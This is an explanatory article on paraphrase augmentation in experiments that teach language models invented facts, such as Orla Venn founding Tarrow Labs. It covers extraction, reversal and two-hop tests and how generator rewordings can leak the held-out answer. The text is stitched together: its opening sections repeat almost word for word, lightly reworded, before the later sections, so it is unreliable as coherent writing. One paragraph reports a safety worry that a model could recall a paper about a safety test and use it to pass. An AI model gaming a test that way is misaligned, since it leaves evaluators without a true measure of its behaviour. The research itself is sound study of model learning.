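# Paraphrase Augmentation in Fact-Learning Experiments: Why Models Need It and How It Can Leak the Answer

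## Teaching a model invented facts and testing what it infers

Paraphrase augmentation means adding many rewordings of the same fact to a language model's training text. Researchers use it in experiments that test whether a model can only repeat the facts it learns or can also work out what they imply. They make up some people, companies or animals, train a model on statements about them, and then ask about something that follows from the statements but that none of them contained. A second language model, the generator, usually writes the rewordings. This is convenient, but a generator told to vary its sentences may write down the conclusion that the trained model was supposed to reach by itself.

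Interest in these experiments comes partly from AI safety. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) worried in *Taken out of context* that a model undergoing a safety test might recall a paper about that test from its training data and use it to pass. The experiments also interest people with the more everyday aim of updating a model's knowledge. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, describes a model that learns in training that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. The model names her new country correctly, but when asked who is head of state in her country of citizenship, it may well name the head of state of her old country.

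### How such an experiment runs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. It does this by lowering the sum of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it) over the whole text. Fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller scale, using text the experimenter picks, after the model has been through a very large round of general training. The formula depends only on each token and the ones before it, with no separate term for facts, so a sentence's word order can determine what the model learns from it.

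Take an invented person, Orla Venn, an invented company, Tarrow Labs, and an invented city, Kesh. The experimenter writes two premises, the facts that the model should learn:

- Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs.
- Tarrow Labs is based in Kesh.

Researchers invent the facts so that they know what the model has already seen. If a model trained on the internet correctly answers where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may have learned this from a biography or from the same question paired with its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that deleting the question from the training data would not rule this out, since a similar question, a French version or an ungrammatical one could still be there. So they made up 100,000 people with six attributes each and trained models from scratch on their biographies. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization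 of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, kept the structure of real knowledge about animals and objects but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with short nonsense words, so that dogs being mammals became gruds being abmes.

Invented facts can be used either to isolate recall or to test inference, though. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses a version of the Allen-Zhu and Li biographies partly because no fact in them follows from any other, which keeps recall separate from reasoning. An experiment on inference needs premises from which another statement does follow. The experimenter tries to keep that statement, called the held-out inference, out of the training text and tests the model on it afterwards.

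Researchers then reword the invented facts. Berglund and colleagues taught models about fictitious chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers in German. They wrote five versions of each chatbot's description by hand, gave ChatGPT a sample of these, asked for thirty "much more varied" sentences, and repeated the request until they had 300 per chatbot. One rewording of "The Pangolin AI replies in German" was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". The model then trains on all of this text by next-token prediction, as it would on any other text.

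What remains is to ask questions, and different questions test different things.

The easiest test is extraction, which asks directly about a trained fact in wording that the training text did not use, such as "Which company did Orla Venn start?" Models can fail even this test. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that a model may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" word for word from its training text and still be unable to answer a question about which city he was born in. They call only the ability to answer such questions extraction, and they call the recitation memorisation.

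A reversal tests the same relation in the opposite order. The premise named Orla Venn before Tarrow Labs, so the reversal gives the model the company and asks for the person, as in "Who founded Tarrow Labs?"

Answering a two-hop question, such as "Where is the company that Orla Venn founded based?", requires both premises. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) describes the standard structure of such a question, which has a source entity (Orla Venn), a target entity (Kesh), and a bridge entity (Tarrow Labs) that the two facts share but the question doesn't name. The model has to get from Orla Venn to Tarrow Labs and from Tarrow Labs to Kesh.

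The model also has to do this without writing down the steps. If it can first write "Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs, and Tarrow Labs is based in Kesh", both facts are in its context when it answers, and the test measures recall and reading. These experiments are meant to test out-of-context reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion from facts learned in training when neither the facts nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives an example about real people, "Who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born?" A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" with no intermediate text has presumably combined two facts internally.

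Models are often bad at combining facts they were taught separately. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, built 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay, Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on the separate facts, and also on worked two-hop examples for 450 of the chains. On the remaining chains, the models could recall the individual facts. They also did well on questions such as where Russ's spouse was born if they could write out the steps, but scored at chance if they could not. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a model with 97% accuracy on single facts about invented people and close to 0% on two-hop questions. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) calls this pattern the "Knowing–Using Gap". The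 pattern isn't universal. When Balesni and colleagues taught only the link from a fictional person to a real thing, such as a programming language, and left the other fact to the model's existing knowledge, accuracy without written steps rose to roughly 20%. But when both facts are new, failure is common enough that a high score is surprising, and the training text is a good place to look for the explanation.

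### Two innocent rewordings

Suppose the generator, working through its quota for Orla Venn, produces this:

"Tarrow Labs was founded by Orla Venn."

Paraphrasing "Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs" as "Tarrow Labs was founded by Orla Venn" preserves the meaning but changes what the model learns to predict. The original sentence trains the model to produce the company's name after the founder's, but not the founder's name after the company's. Models that see a fact in only one order generally fail when questioned in the other order, which is called the reversal curse. The passive paraphrase trains the missing order. Once it is in the training text, "Who founded Tarrow Labs?" is an extraction question, and a correct answer doesn't show whether the model can reverse a fact it saw in only one order.

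Another sentence from the same batch might begin:

"Orla Venn, founder of the Kesh company Tarrow Labs, …"

Here "Kesh" appears a few words after "Orla Venn" and before the company's name, so the model practices going directly from the founder to the city without the bridge entity. When Balesni and colleagues put the two facts of a chain in the same training document, always in logical order, two-hop accuracy rose above zero. They suspect that the person at the start of the chain then becomes directly predictive of the city at the end. In their main experiment, they kept the facts in separate documents to prevent this. A generator undoes that separation when it adds a descriptive phrase that brings the two facts together.

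Both sentences are leaks, meaning training text that states the held-out inference or does part of the reasoning for the model. Neither is false or looks odd.

Shi's results suggest how much it matters whether the answer itself was a training target. A standard benchmark for edited facts mixes two types of multi-hop question. In the first, the answer is the newly taught item (the model learned "Japan", and "Japan" is correct). In the second, the new item is only the bridge to the answer, such as Japan's head of state. With plain fine-tuning, models answer 81 to 89% of the first type correctly and about 30% of the second. In the test set for one of Shi's three models, 241 of 300 cases were of the easier first type. No generator had leaked answers here, and the two types also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, an average over that test set would be a poor measure of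 whether the model can draw a further inference from a new fact.

### The dilemma

Training on the two premises exactly as written rules out a leak, but it makes failures hard to interpret. A model trained on only one wording of a fact often cannot answer even direct questions about it. If it fails to say where Orla Venn's company is based, it may not have learned the premises in a usable form, and the failure may have nothing to do with inference. A model trained on many rewordings has probably learned the premises, but it may answer correctly only because one of the rewordings contained the answer. Balesni and colleagues warn researchers in this field against both "spurious failures", which paraphrase augmentation makes less likely, and "spurious successes", which it makes more likely.

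A doubtful failure is easier to check than a doubtful success. The experimenter can ask the extraction question, and if the model can't name the company Orla Venn started, its failure to answer "Kesh" is little evidence about its ability to infer, so the result can be discarded. No further question can settle a doubtful success, because the answer "Kesh" looks the same whether the model inferred it or recalled it. Evans concedes that with real-world facts researchers often do not know for sure whether a model inferred or recalled an answer, and that they rely on examples that seem very unlikely to be memorised. In fine-tuning experiments, the experimenter has the fine-tuning text and can check whether it contains the answer.

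How much work it takes to check rewordings for leaks depends on where they came from. Balesni and colleagues used thirty fixed templates per question, which anyone can read in a few minutes. Berglund and colleagues had 3,000 generated descriptions. They checked by hand that none contained an example of a chatbot doing its task, which was the leak that mattered for their test.

### What "the same meaning" permits

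Telling the generator to reword a sentence and keep its meaning isn't enough to prevent all this, because "the same meaning" can mean at least three things, and the generator may act on any of them.

The narrowest rule is that a paraphrase must keep the same content in the same order. "It was Orla Venn who started Tarrow Labs" would pass. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) followed this rule when they reworded facts about invented celebrities, always keeping the name and the description in their original order, though the content changed slightly. A plain statement that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" became one in which she was "acclaimed" and the work was a "virtual reality masterpiece". These details were not in the premise, but they do no harm because they don't affect the reversal being tested.

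A wider reading of "paraphrase" includes any logically equivalent sentence, whatever the order of the names. This is the strict, logical definition, and the passive meets it about as well as any paraphrase can. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) opens with an active and a passive sentence about a firm that built a bridge. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) lists 25 ways to paraphrase and remarks that a change of voice often preserves meaning most strictly. It also lists converse substitution, as in "Google bought YouTube" and "YouTube was sold to Google". A generator that follows this definition will therefore eventually reverse the order of the names, and the result will be a correct paraphrase. Lampinen and colleagues wanted such reversals. One of their prompts mentions phrasings that are "logically equivalent"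 and gives as a model answer that if trillips are taller than zax, zax are shorter than trillips.

The broadest reading allows anything that follows from the text. In another prompt, Lampinen and colleagues give a model the whole training set and ask for "all the logical consequences" of a given document. They say openly that they add these inferences to the data to improve the results of fine-tuning. In an experiment that tests whether the fine-tuned model can make an inference itself, the same prompt would put the answers in its training data.

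In theory, equivalence is clearly distinct from consequence. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis say that a text entails a statement if someone who trusts the text would conclude that the statement is most likely true, and that two texts are paraphrases if each entails the other. But both definitions are relative to background knowledge. Let B be the knowledge that speaker and hearer already share. Two sentences with meanings φ₁ and φ₂ are paraphrases if φ₁ together with B entails φ₂, and φ₂ together with B entails φ₁.

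Suppose φ₁ is "Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs" and φ₂ is "Orla Venn founded the Kesh company Tarrow Labs". If B is empty, φ₂ entails φ₁ but φ₁ does not entail φ₂, so they are not paraphrases. If B contains "Tarrow Labs is based in Kesh", each entails the other, so they are. A generator whose prompt includes both φ₁ and the fact about Kesh has arguably been given that B, and can merge the two while preserving meaning in this sense. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis acknowledge that it may be unclear what belongs in B.

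People often draw on outside knowledge when they paraphrase. Bhagat and Hovy labelled the differences between paired sentences in two collections of paraphrases. Changes that rely on outside knowledge, such as replacing "the government" with "Bush", made up 6% of the differences in one collection and 32% in the other. Changes of voice made up about 1% in each. The samples had only thirty sentence pairs each, and neither involved language models, so the proportions may not hold for a model told to vary its paraphrases as much as possible. I suspect such a model would use more passives.

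## Teaching a model invented facts and testing what it infers

Paraphrase augmentation means adding many rewordings of the same fact to a language model's training text. Researchers use it in experiments that test whether a model can infer what its learned facts imply or only repeat them. They invent people, companies or animals, train a model on statements about them, and then ask it about something that follows from the statements but appears in none of them. A second language model, the generator, usually writes the rewordings. This is convenient, but a generator told to vary its sentences may write down the conclusion that the trained model was supposed to infer.

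Interest in these experiments comes partly from AI safety. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, worried that a model might recall a paper about a safety test from its training data and use it to pass that test. Others have the more practical aim of updating a model's knowledge. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, describes a model that learns in training that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. The model names her new country correctly, but when asked for her country's head of state, it may well name that of her old country.

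### How such an experiment runs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next, by lowering the sum of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it) over the whole text. Fine-tuning is a much smaller round of training, on text the experimenter picks, that follows a very large general round. The formula contains only tokens and the tokens before them, with no term for facts, so a sentence's word order can determine what the model learns from it.

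Take an invented person, Orla Venn, an invented company, Tarrow Labs, and an invented city, Kesh. The experimenter writes two premises, the facts that the model should learn:

- Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs.
- Tarrow Labs is based in Kesh.

Researchers invent the facts to guard against the possibility that the model has already seen the test questions. A model trained on the internet may have learned where Abraham Lincoln was born from a biography, or it may have seen that very question with its answer. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) point out that deleting the question from the training data would not rule this out, since a similar question, a French version or an ungrammatical one could remain. They therefore made up 100,000 people with six attributes each and trained models from scratch on their biographies. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context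 learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) kept the structure of real knowledge about animals and objects but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with short nonsense words. For example, the fact that dogs are mammals became the fact that gruds are abmes.

Invented facts can be used to study either recall or inference, but the two call for different kinds of facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses a version of the Allen-Zhu and Li biographies partly because no fact in them follows from any other, which keeps recall separate from reasoning. An experiment on inference needs premises that imply a further statement, called the held-out inference. The experimenter tries to keep this statement out of the training text and tests the model on it afterwards.

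Next, researchers reword the facts. Berglund and colleagues taught models about fictitious chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers in German. They wrote five versions of each chatbot's description by hand, gave ChatGPT a sample of them, and asked for thirty "much more varied" sentences, repeating the request until they had 300 per chatbot. For example, "The Pangolin AI replies in German" became "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". The model then trains on all of this text by next-token prediction, as it would on any other text.

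What remains is to ask questions, and different questions test different things.

The mildest test is a direct question about a trained fact, in wording that the training text did not use, such as "Which company did Orla Venn start?" This is called extraction. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that a model may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" word for word as in its training text and still be unable to answer a question about which city he was born in. They use "extraction" only for the ability to answer such questions, and call reciting the training text memorisation.

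A reversal tests the same relation in the opposite direction. The premise names Orla Venn before Tarrow Labs, but the question "Who founded Tarrow Labs?" gives the model the company and asks for the person.

Answering a two-hop question, such as "Where is the company that Orla Venn founded based?", requires both premises. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) gives the standard breakdown into a source entity (Orla Venn), a bridge entity (Tarrow Labs), and a target entity (Kesh). The two facts share the bridge entity, but the question doesn't name it. The model has to get from Venn to the company and from the company to the city.

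The model also has to combine the facts without writing the steps down. If it may first write "Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs, and Tarrow Labs is based in Kesh", both facts are in its context when it answers, and the test becomes recall plus reading. These experiments are meant to test out-of-context reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion from facts learned in training when neither the facts nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" with no intermediate text has presumably combined two facts internally.

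Models are often bad at combining facts they have learned separately. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, built 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay, Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on the separate facts, and also on worked two-hop examples for 450 of the chains. On the remaining chains, the models could recall each fact. They also did well on two-hop questions, such as where Russ's spouse was born, when they could write out the steps, but scored at chance when they could not. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a model with 97% accuracy on single facts about invented people and close to 0% on two-hop questions. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) calls this pattern the "Knowing–Using Gap".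 Accuracy without written steps rose to roughly 20% when Balesni and colleagues taught only the link from a fictional person to a real thing, such as a programming language, and left the other fact to the model's existing knowledge. But when both facts are new, failure is common enough that a high score is surprising, and the training text is a good place to look for the explanation.

### Two innocent rewordings

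Suppose the generator, working through its quota for Orla Venn, produces this:

"Tarrow Labs was founded by Orla Venn."

A passive paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original sentence but can leak the answer to a reversal test. "Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs" trains the model to continue "Orla Venn founded" with the company's name. It doesn't train the model to produce "Orla Venn" after the company's name, and models that see a fact in only one order generally fail when asked about it in the other order (the reversal curse). The passive version, "Tarrow Labs was founded by Orla Venn", supplies the missing practice. Once it is in the training text, "Who founded Tarrow Labs?" is an extraction question, so the experimenter learns nothing about reversal even if the model answers correctly.

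Another sentence from the same batch might begin:

"Orla Venn, founder of the Kesh company Tarrow Labs, …"

Here "Kesh" appears a few words after "Orla Venn" and before the company's name, so the model is trained to go directly from the founder to the city without using the bridge entity. When Balesni and colleagues put the two facts of a chain in the same training document, always in logical order, two-hop accuracy rose above zero. They suspected that the person at the start of the chain had become directly predictive of the city at the end. Their main experiment kept the facts in separate documents, but a generator undoes that separation if it adds a single phrase describing one fact to a paraphrase of the other.

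Both sentences are leaks, meaning training text that states the held-out inference or does part of the inference for the model. Neither is false or looks odd.

Whether the answer itself was a training target seems to matter a lot in Shi's results. A standard benchmark for edited facts mixes two kinds of multi-hop question. In the first, the answer is the newly taught item (the model learned "Japan", and "Japan" is correct). In the second, the new item is only a bridge to the answer, such as Japan's head of state. Plain fine-tuning gets 81 to 89% of the first kind right and about 30% of the second. No generator had leaked anything here, and the comparison isn't clean because the questions differ in other ways too. But in the test set for one of Shi's three models, 241 of 300 cases were of the first kind, so an average over that set would be a poor measure of whether the model can take a further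 step from a new fact.

### The dilemma

Training on the two premises exactly as written, without rewordings, prevents leaks but makes failures hard to interpret. A model trained on a single wording of a fact often cannot answer even direct questions about it. If it fails to say where Orla Venn's company is based, it may never have learned the premises in a usable form, and the failure may have nothing to do with inference. With many rewordings, the model has probably learned the premises, but it may answer correctly because one of the rewordings contained the answer. Balesni and colleagues warn researchers in this field against both "spurious failures" and "spurious successes", and paraphrase augmentation reduces the risk of the first while increasing the risk of the second.

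A doubtful failure is easier to check than a doubtful success. If the model can't answer the extraction question about which company Orla Venn started, its failure on the Kesh question means little, and the experimenter can discard the result. No further question can check a doubtful success, because the model gives the same answer, "Kesh", whether it inferred or recalled it. Evans concedes that researchers often don't know which has happened and fall back on examples that seem very unlikely to be memorised. Fine-tuning experiments have an advantage here because the experimenter has the fine-tuning text and can check whether it contains the answer.

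The amount of checking needed depends on where the rewordings came from. Balesni and colleagues used thirty fixed templates per question, which anyone can read in a few minutes. Berglund and colleagues had 3,000 descriptions of chatbots, nearly all from the generator. They checked by hand that the rewordings contained no example of a chatbot doing its task, the leak that mattered for their test.

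### What "the same meaning" permits

Telling the generator to reword the sentence but keep its meaning may not prevent these problems, because "the same meaning" can be read in at least three ways, and the generator may act on any of them.

The narrowest standard for a paraphrase is the same content in the same order. "It was Orla Venn who started Tarrow Labs" would meet it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) always kept the name and the description in their original order when rewording facts about invented celebrities, but the content changed slightly. For example, a plain statement that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" became one that called her "acclaimed" and the work a "virtual reality masterpiece". These details were not in the original statement, but they do no harm because they don't affect the reversal being tested.

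A wider definition of paraphrase includes any logically equivalent sentence, whatever order the names come in. By this standard, the passive is one of the closest paraphrases of an active sentence. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, open with an active and a passive sentence about a firm that built a bridge. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, list 25 ways of making a paraphrase and note that a change of voice often preserves meaning most strictly. They also list converse substitution, as in "Google bought YouTube" and "YouTube was sold to Google". A generator that follows this definition will therefore reverse the order of the names sooner or later, and it will be correct to do so. Lampinen and colleagues wanted these reversals, and one of their prompts mentions "logically equivalent" phrasings and gives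 the sample answer that if trillips are taller than zax, zax are shorter than trillips.

The broadest reading includes anything that follows from the text. In another prompt, Lampinen and colleagues give a model the whole training set and ask for "all the logical consequences" of a given document. They state openly that they add these inferences to the data to improve the results of fine-tuning. In an experiment that tests whether the fine-tuned model can draw those inferences itself, the same prompt would put the answers in the training data.

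Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis draw a sharp line between equivalence and consequence, but they define both relative to background knowledge. In their definitions, a text entails a statement if someone who trusts the text would conclude that the statement is most likely true, and two texts are paraphrases if each entails the other. If B is the knowledge that all users of the language share, two sentences with meanings φ₁ and φ₂ are paraphrases if φ₁ together with B entails φ₂, and φ₂ together with B entails φ₁.

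Let φ₁ be "Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs" and φ₂ be "Orla Venn founded the Kesh company Tarrow Labs". If B is empty, φ₂ entails φ₁ but φ₁ doesn't entail φ₂, so φ₂ is not a paraphrase. If B contains "Tarrow Labs is based in Kesh", each sentence entails the other, and φ₂ counts as a paraphrase. A generator with both premises in its prompt arguably has that B, so it can merge them and still preserve meaning under this definition. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis acknowledge that it may be unclear what belongs in B.

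People often draw on outside knowledge when they paraphrase. Bhagat and Hovy labelled the differences between paired sentences in two collections of paraphrases. Changes that rest on outside knowledge, such as replacing "the government" with "Bush", made up 6% of the differences in one collection and 32% in the other. Changes between active and passive voice made up about 1% in each. These proportions may not hold for paraphrases written by today's generators, because the samples were small (thirty sentence pairs from each collection) and date from long before those generators existed. A generator told to vary its wording as much as possible could well write more passives.

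For a reversal test, only rewordings that keep the original order are safe. In a companion paper on manipulating knowledge, Allen-Zhu and Li require that neither the test questions nor "their equivalent forms" appear in the training data, and the passive sentence "Tarrow Labs was founded by Orla Venn" fails that requirement. The same sentence is safe for a two-hop test because it does not mention Kesh, but a sentence that combines both premises gives the city away. A generator will not follow these limits unless they are stated explicitly. Berglund and colleagues prompted a chatbot for new phrasing and a new style, required a few specific words, and filtered out any sentence that lacked them. That suited their test, but if the required words were "Orla Venn" and "Tarrow Labs", the same filter would accept both the passive sentence and the one that combines the premises.

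## Evidence that models need a fact in many wordings

Researchers reword invented facts because repeating them in the same words mostly failed when several groups tried it in 2023. Two of the founding papers appeared that September and another in December. In their experiments, a model could be trained on a sentence hundreds of times and still be unable to use the fact it stated. Later work has complicated these findings about how many rewordings a model needs and what it needs them for.

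### Copies against paraphrases

Berglund and colleagues ran their simplest test, Experiment 1a, on the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on one-sentence descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. Besides Pangolin, these included Aardvark, which gives the international calling code of a named country, Raccoon, which gives the opposite of an adjective, and Quokka, which answers every question by saying that it is helpful, harmless and honest. The training text contained 300 copies of each description, and the model went through it up to five times. The test prompts named a chatbot and gave it an input, such as a question about the weather, without mentioning its task. When the prompt named Pangolin, the model had to answer in German to be scored correct.

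Across 100 inputs for each chatbot, the model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. One pass through the copies gave a better score than five, so more repetition didn't help.

In Experiment 1b they replaced the 300 copies of each description with 300 different rewordings, and accuracy rose to 17%.

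Adding paraphrases often makes a training set larger as well as more varied. To separate these effects, Berglund and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and changed only the share of paraphrases, with copies making up the rest. With 300 documents per chatbot, accuracy was about 0% when there were no paraphrases and clearly above the 2% baseline when 10% of the documents, or 30 per chatbot, were paraphrases. The number of statements about each chatbot stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the difference.

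The training sets in this comparison also included demonstrations, in which three additional chatbots perform their own tasks, so that the model could learn that a chatbot's description is related to its behaviour. With demonstrations but no paraphrases, the model scored about 0%. Adding demonstrations to paraphrases roughly doubled the score, from 17% to 37%.

### Wording and order

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model could extract facts from its training text, an easier task than acting like a chatbot. They trained a small model on their invented biographies, in which each attribute, such as birth date, university or employer, has its own sentence. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the same kinds of question about the other half. With one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first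 token of an attribute from the preceding text with more than 99% accuracy. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Using larger models and training for more than a thousand passes through the biographies did not fix this.

Even the 9.7% came largely from birth dates, of which the model got 33% right. It did poorly on the other attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li explain the difference by noting that the birth date always came directly after the person's name.

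They then varied the biographies by drawing each sentence from a pool of about fifty templates and shuffling the order of the sentences. The templates let them write several biographies of one person in different words.

| What the model read about each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One biography, shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
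| Five differently worded biographies, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five differently worded biographies, each shuffled | 96.6% |

The 70% result came from shuffling the sentences in the biographies without rewording them. Shuffling improved extraction more than rewriting did, so part of the apparent need for paraphrases is a need for varied sentence order. In the standard biographies, only the opening sentence names the person and the others use a pronoun, so shuffling puts a different attribute next to the name each time. Replacing the pronouns with the full name also helped, and translating the biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40%.

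Shuffling the sentences in each person's single biography once lowered accuracy. This isn't evidence against shuffling, because each person still had only one biography in one order, and that order now differed from person to person. Allen-Zhu and Li say only that this makes extraction harder. Accuracy probably fell because the birth date no longer had a fixed place after the name. A 33% score on birth date, one of six attributes, contributes 5.5 points to the average, more than half of the original 9.7%. An experimenter who picks a random template for each fact, but shows the fact only in that template, makes the same mistake, because the wording varies across the training text but not for any single fact.

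This finding complicates experiments on short premises. Shuffling a biography's sentences is unlikely to reveal much. But a premise like "Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs" is a single sentence, so researchers can only rearrange its words, and some rearrangements put the company before the founder, which could give away the answer.

### Paraphrasing the news

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, tested three models with 7 billion parameters each (Mistral, Llama 2 and Orca 2) on real facts from after their training data ended. They collected Wikipedia passages about events in the United States between August and November 2023 and wrote 910 four-choice questions about them with the help of GPT-4. GPT-4 also produced ten paraphrases of each passage. Accuracy rose with every paraphrase they added, for all three models.

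The gains were moderate. Mistral scored 48.1% before fine-tuning, 50.4% after training on the original passages and 58.8% after training on all the paraphrases. Training on the original passages lowered Llama 2's score from 35.3% to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while training on all the paraphrases raised it to 39.2%. Mistral reached 87.5% when it could look up the relevant passages while answering, so training on ten paraphrases gave just over a quarter of the improvement that lookup did.

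This is weaker evidence for variety than the chatbot experiment, because each added paraphrase also made the training text longer. The rising curve therefore reflects the amount of text as well as its variety. The result does show that the effect isn't limited to GPT-3 or to invented chatbots and template biographies.

### How many rewordings researchers use now

Researchers have not agreed on how many paraphrases a model needs. Recent work uses anywhere from nine per document to thousands, and the higher counts often have little basis in measurements of how many are necessary.

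In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) study whether a model that learns a fact in one language can answer questions about it in another. They invented 2,048 facts, for example that Arqous is a spice made from celery stalks. For each fact, they used GPT-5.5-mini to generate 200 to 300 documents per language, averaging about twenty tokens, in the style of blog posts, advertisements, news items and forum replies. They note that Allen-Zhu and Li found five versions sufficient, but say they used more to imitate the way facts appear in ordinary text.

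They also measured how accuracy depends on the number of exposures to a fact during training. For a model with 360 million parameters, accuracy on four-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000. In English it rose from 34% to 96%. But a fact with 300 documents can reach 1,000 exposures only if the documents repeat, so the curve shows the effect of how often the model sees a fact. An experimenter can't use it to decide how many different wordings to write.

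The studies that use the most rewrites aim only to teach a model a set of documents and have no inference test to protect. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on rewritten versions of 200 Wikipedia passages, then asked it 974 questions without showing it the passages. The model scored 31.3% before this training, 58.2% with five rewrites per passage, and 70.7% with 27. With 3,200 rewrites per passage, the most tested, it reached 91.3%, almost exactly what it scores with the passage in its prompt. Five versions were far from enough for free text, though they were nearly enough for template biographies, which cover the same six attributes for everyone.

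Most of those 3,200 rewrites were not strict paraphrases, because Tang and colleagues used seven prompts to request things such as case studies, discussions between two readers, and the direct and indirect consequences of a passage. Ordinary rephrasing did nearly as well, scoring 86.9% with the same number of training tokens.

Their comparison also offers newer evidence that variety matters apart from quantity. An earlier method called SEAL uses reinforcement learning to train the generator, rewarding it for text that improves the trained model's answers. SEAL reached only 74.2% with the same number of tokens as the other methods. Tang and colleagues measured how far each method's text could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses well. SEAL's text compressed by a factor of about 19, and the ordinary rephrasings by about 5. The measurement covers only five source articles, and the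 methods differ in content as well as variety. Still, the result resembles the GPT-3 result in that a large volume of similar text stopped producing gains.

### Measurements on newer models

In 2026, two groups tested whether the need for rewording seen in GPT-3 and the small models of 2023 had disappeared. Both found that it persists under some conditions.

In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued the general training of open OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. During this training, they inserted research papers, court opinions and medical case reports that appeared after the models' original training data ended. In one condition, the model saw the original document repeatedly, while in another it cycled through the original and nine paraphrases by GPT-4.1. They then tested the models on facts stated in the documents and on conclusions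 that follow from them.

The answer depended on model size and batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each weight update). The inserted documents took up a fixed amount of each batch and general web text filled the rest, so larger batches diluted the documents more. With small batches, paraphrases helped every model with at least 7 billion parameters and slightly harmed the smallest one. When trained on repeated originals, the 7-billion-parameter model improved at drawing conclusions for about twenty exposures and then became sharply worse. With paraphrases, it kept improving for about forty exposures.

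The advantage of paraphrases shrank with larger batches. At a batch size of 256, repeated originals worked almost as well as paraphrases on questions about conclusions, and better on stated facts in two of the models. At 1,024 there was no consistent difference. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 37.5% of factual questions correctly with paraphrases and 37.2% without, compared with 34.3% before it had seen the documents. On questions about conclusions, neither condition raised its score more than a point above the initial 41.3%. Adding versions of the documents rewritten as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page raised that score to 49.2%. Changing the genre therefore helped where paraphrasing had not, although a generator that explains a document also has more opportunity to state its conclusions.

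Lee and colleagues use the batch-size result to explain a conflict in the literature. Allen-Zhu and Li found very large gains from rewording with a batch size of 96, whereas Chang and colleagues reported in 2024 that paraphrases made factual learning worse with a batch size of 2,048. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that paraphrases help partly by preventing overfitting, where the model adapts so closely to one exact text that it does worse on anything else. Diluting the text with other material has a similar effect, so a model that gets one benefits less from the other. The explanation is plausible, but the batch-size experiment used only six documents, so the point at which paraphrases stop helping is uncertain.

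Fine-tuning experiments on invented facts tend to use conditions in which rewording helps. The GPT-3 experiments used a batch size of 8, and in the main runs the training text was entirely about chatbots. Berglund and colleagues also tried mixing in ordinary web text. Accuracy with paraphrases fell only modestly even when web text made up 80% of the training set, but they did not report whether the same mixture would have let the model learn from copies that weren't reworded. That comparison would be useful because web text is easy to obtain and can't leak an invented conclusion.

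The other group worked in a setting closer to the inference experiments. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. One fact is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In some runs they repeated a single statement of the fact in two fixed formats, and in others they used 24 varied examples. The test questions ranged from direct ones about what happens to Zorvathine in the cold to ones that require a further step, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

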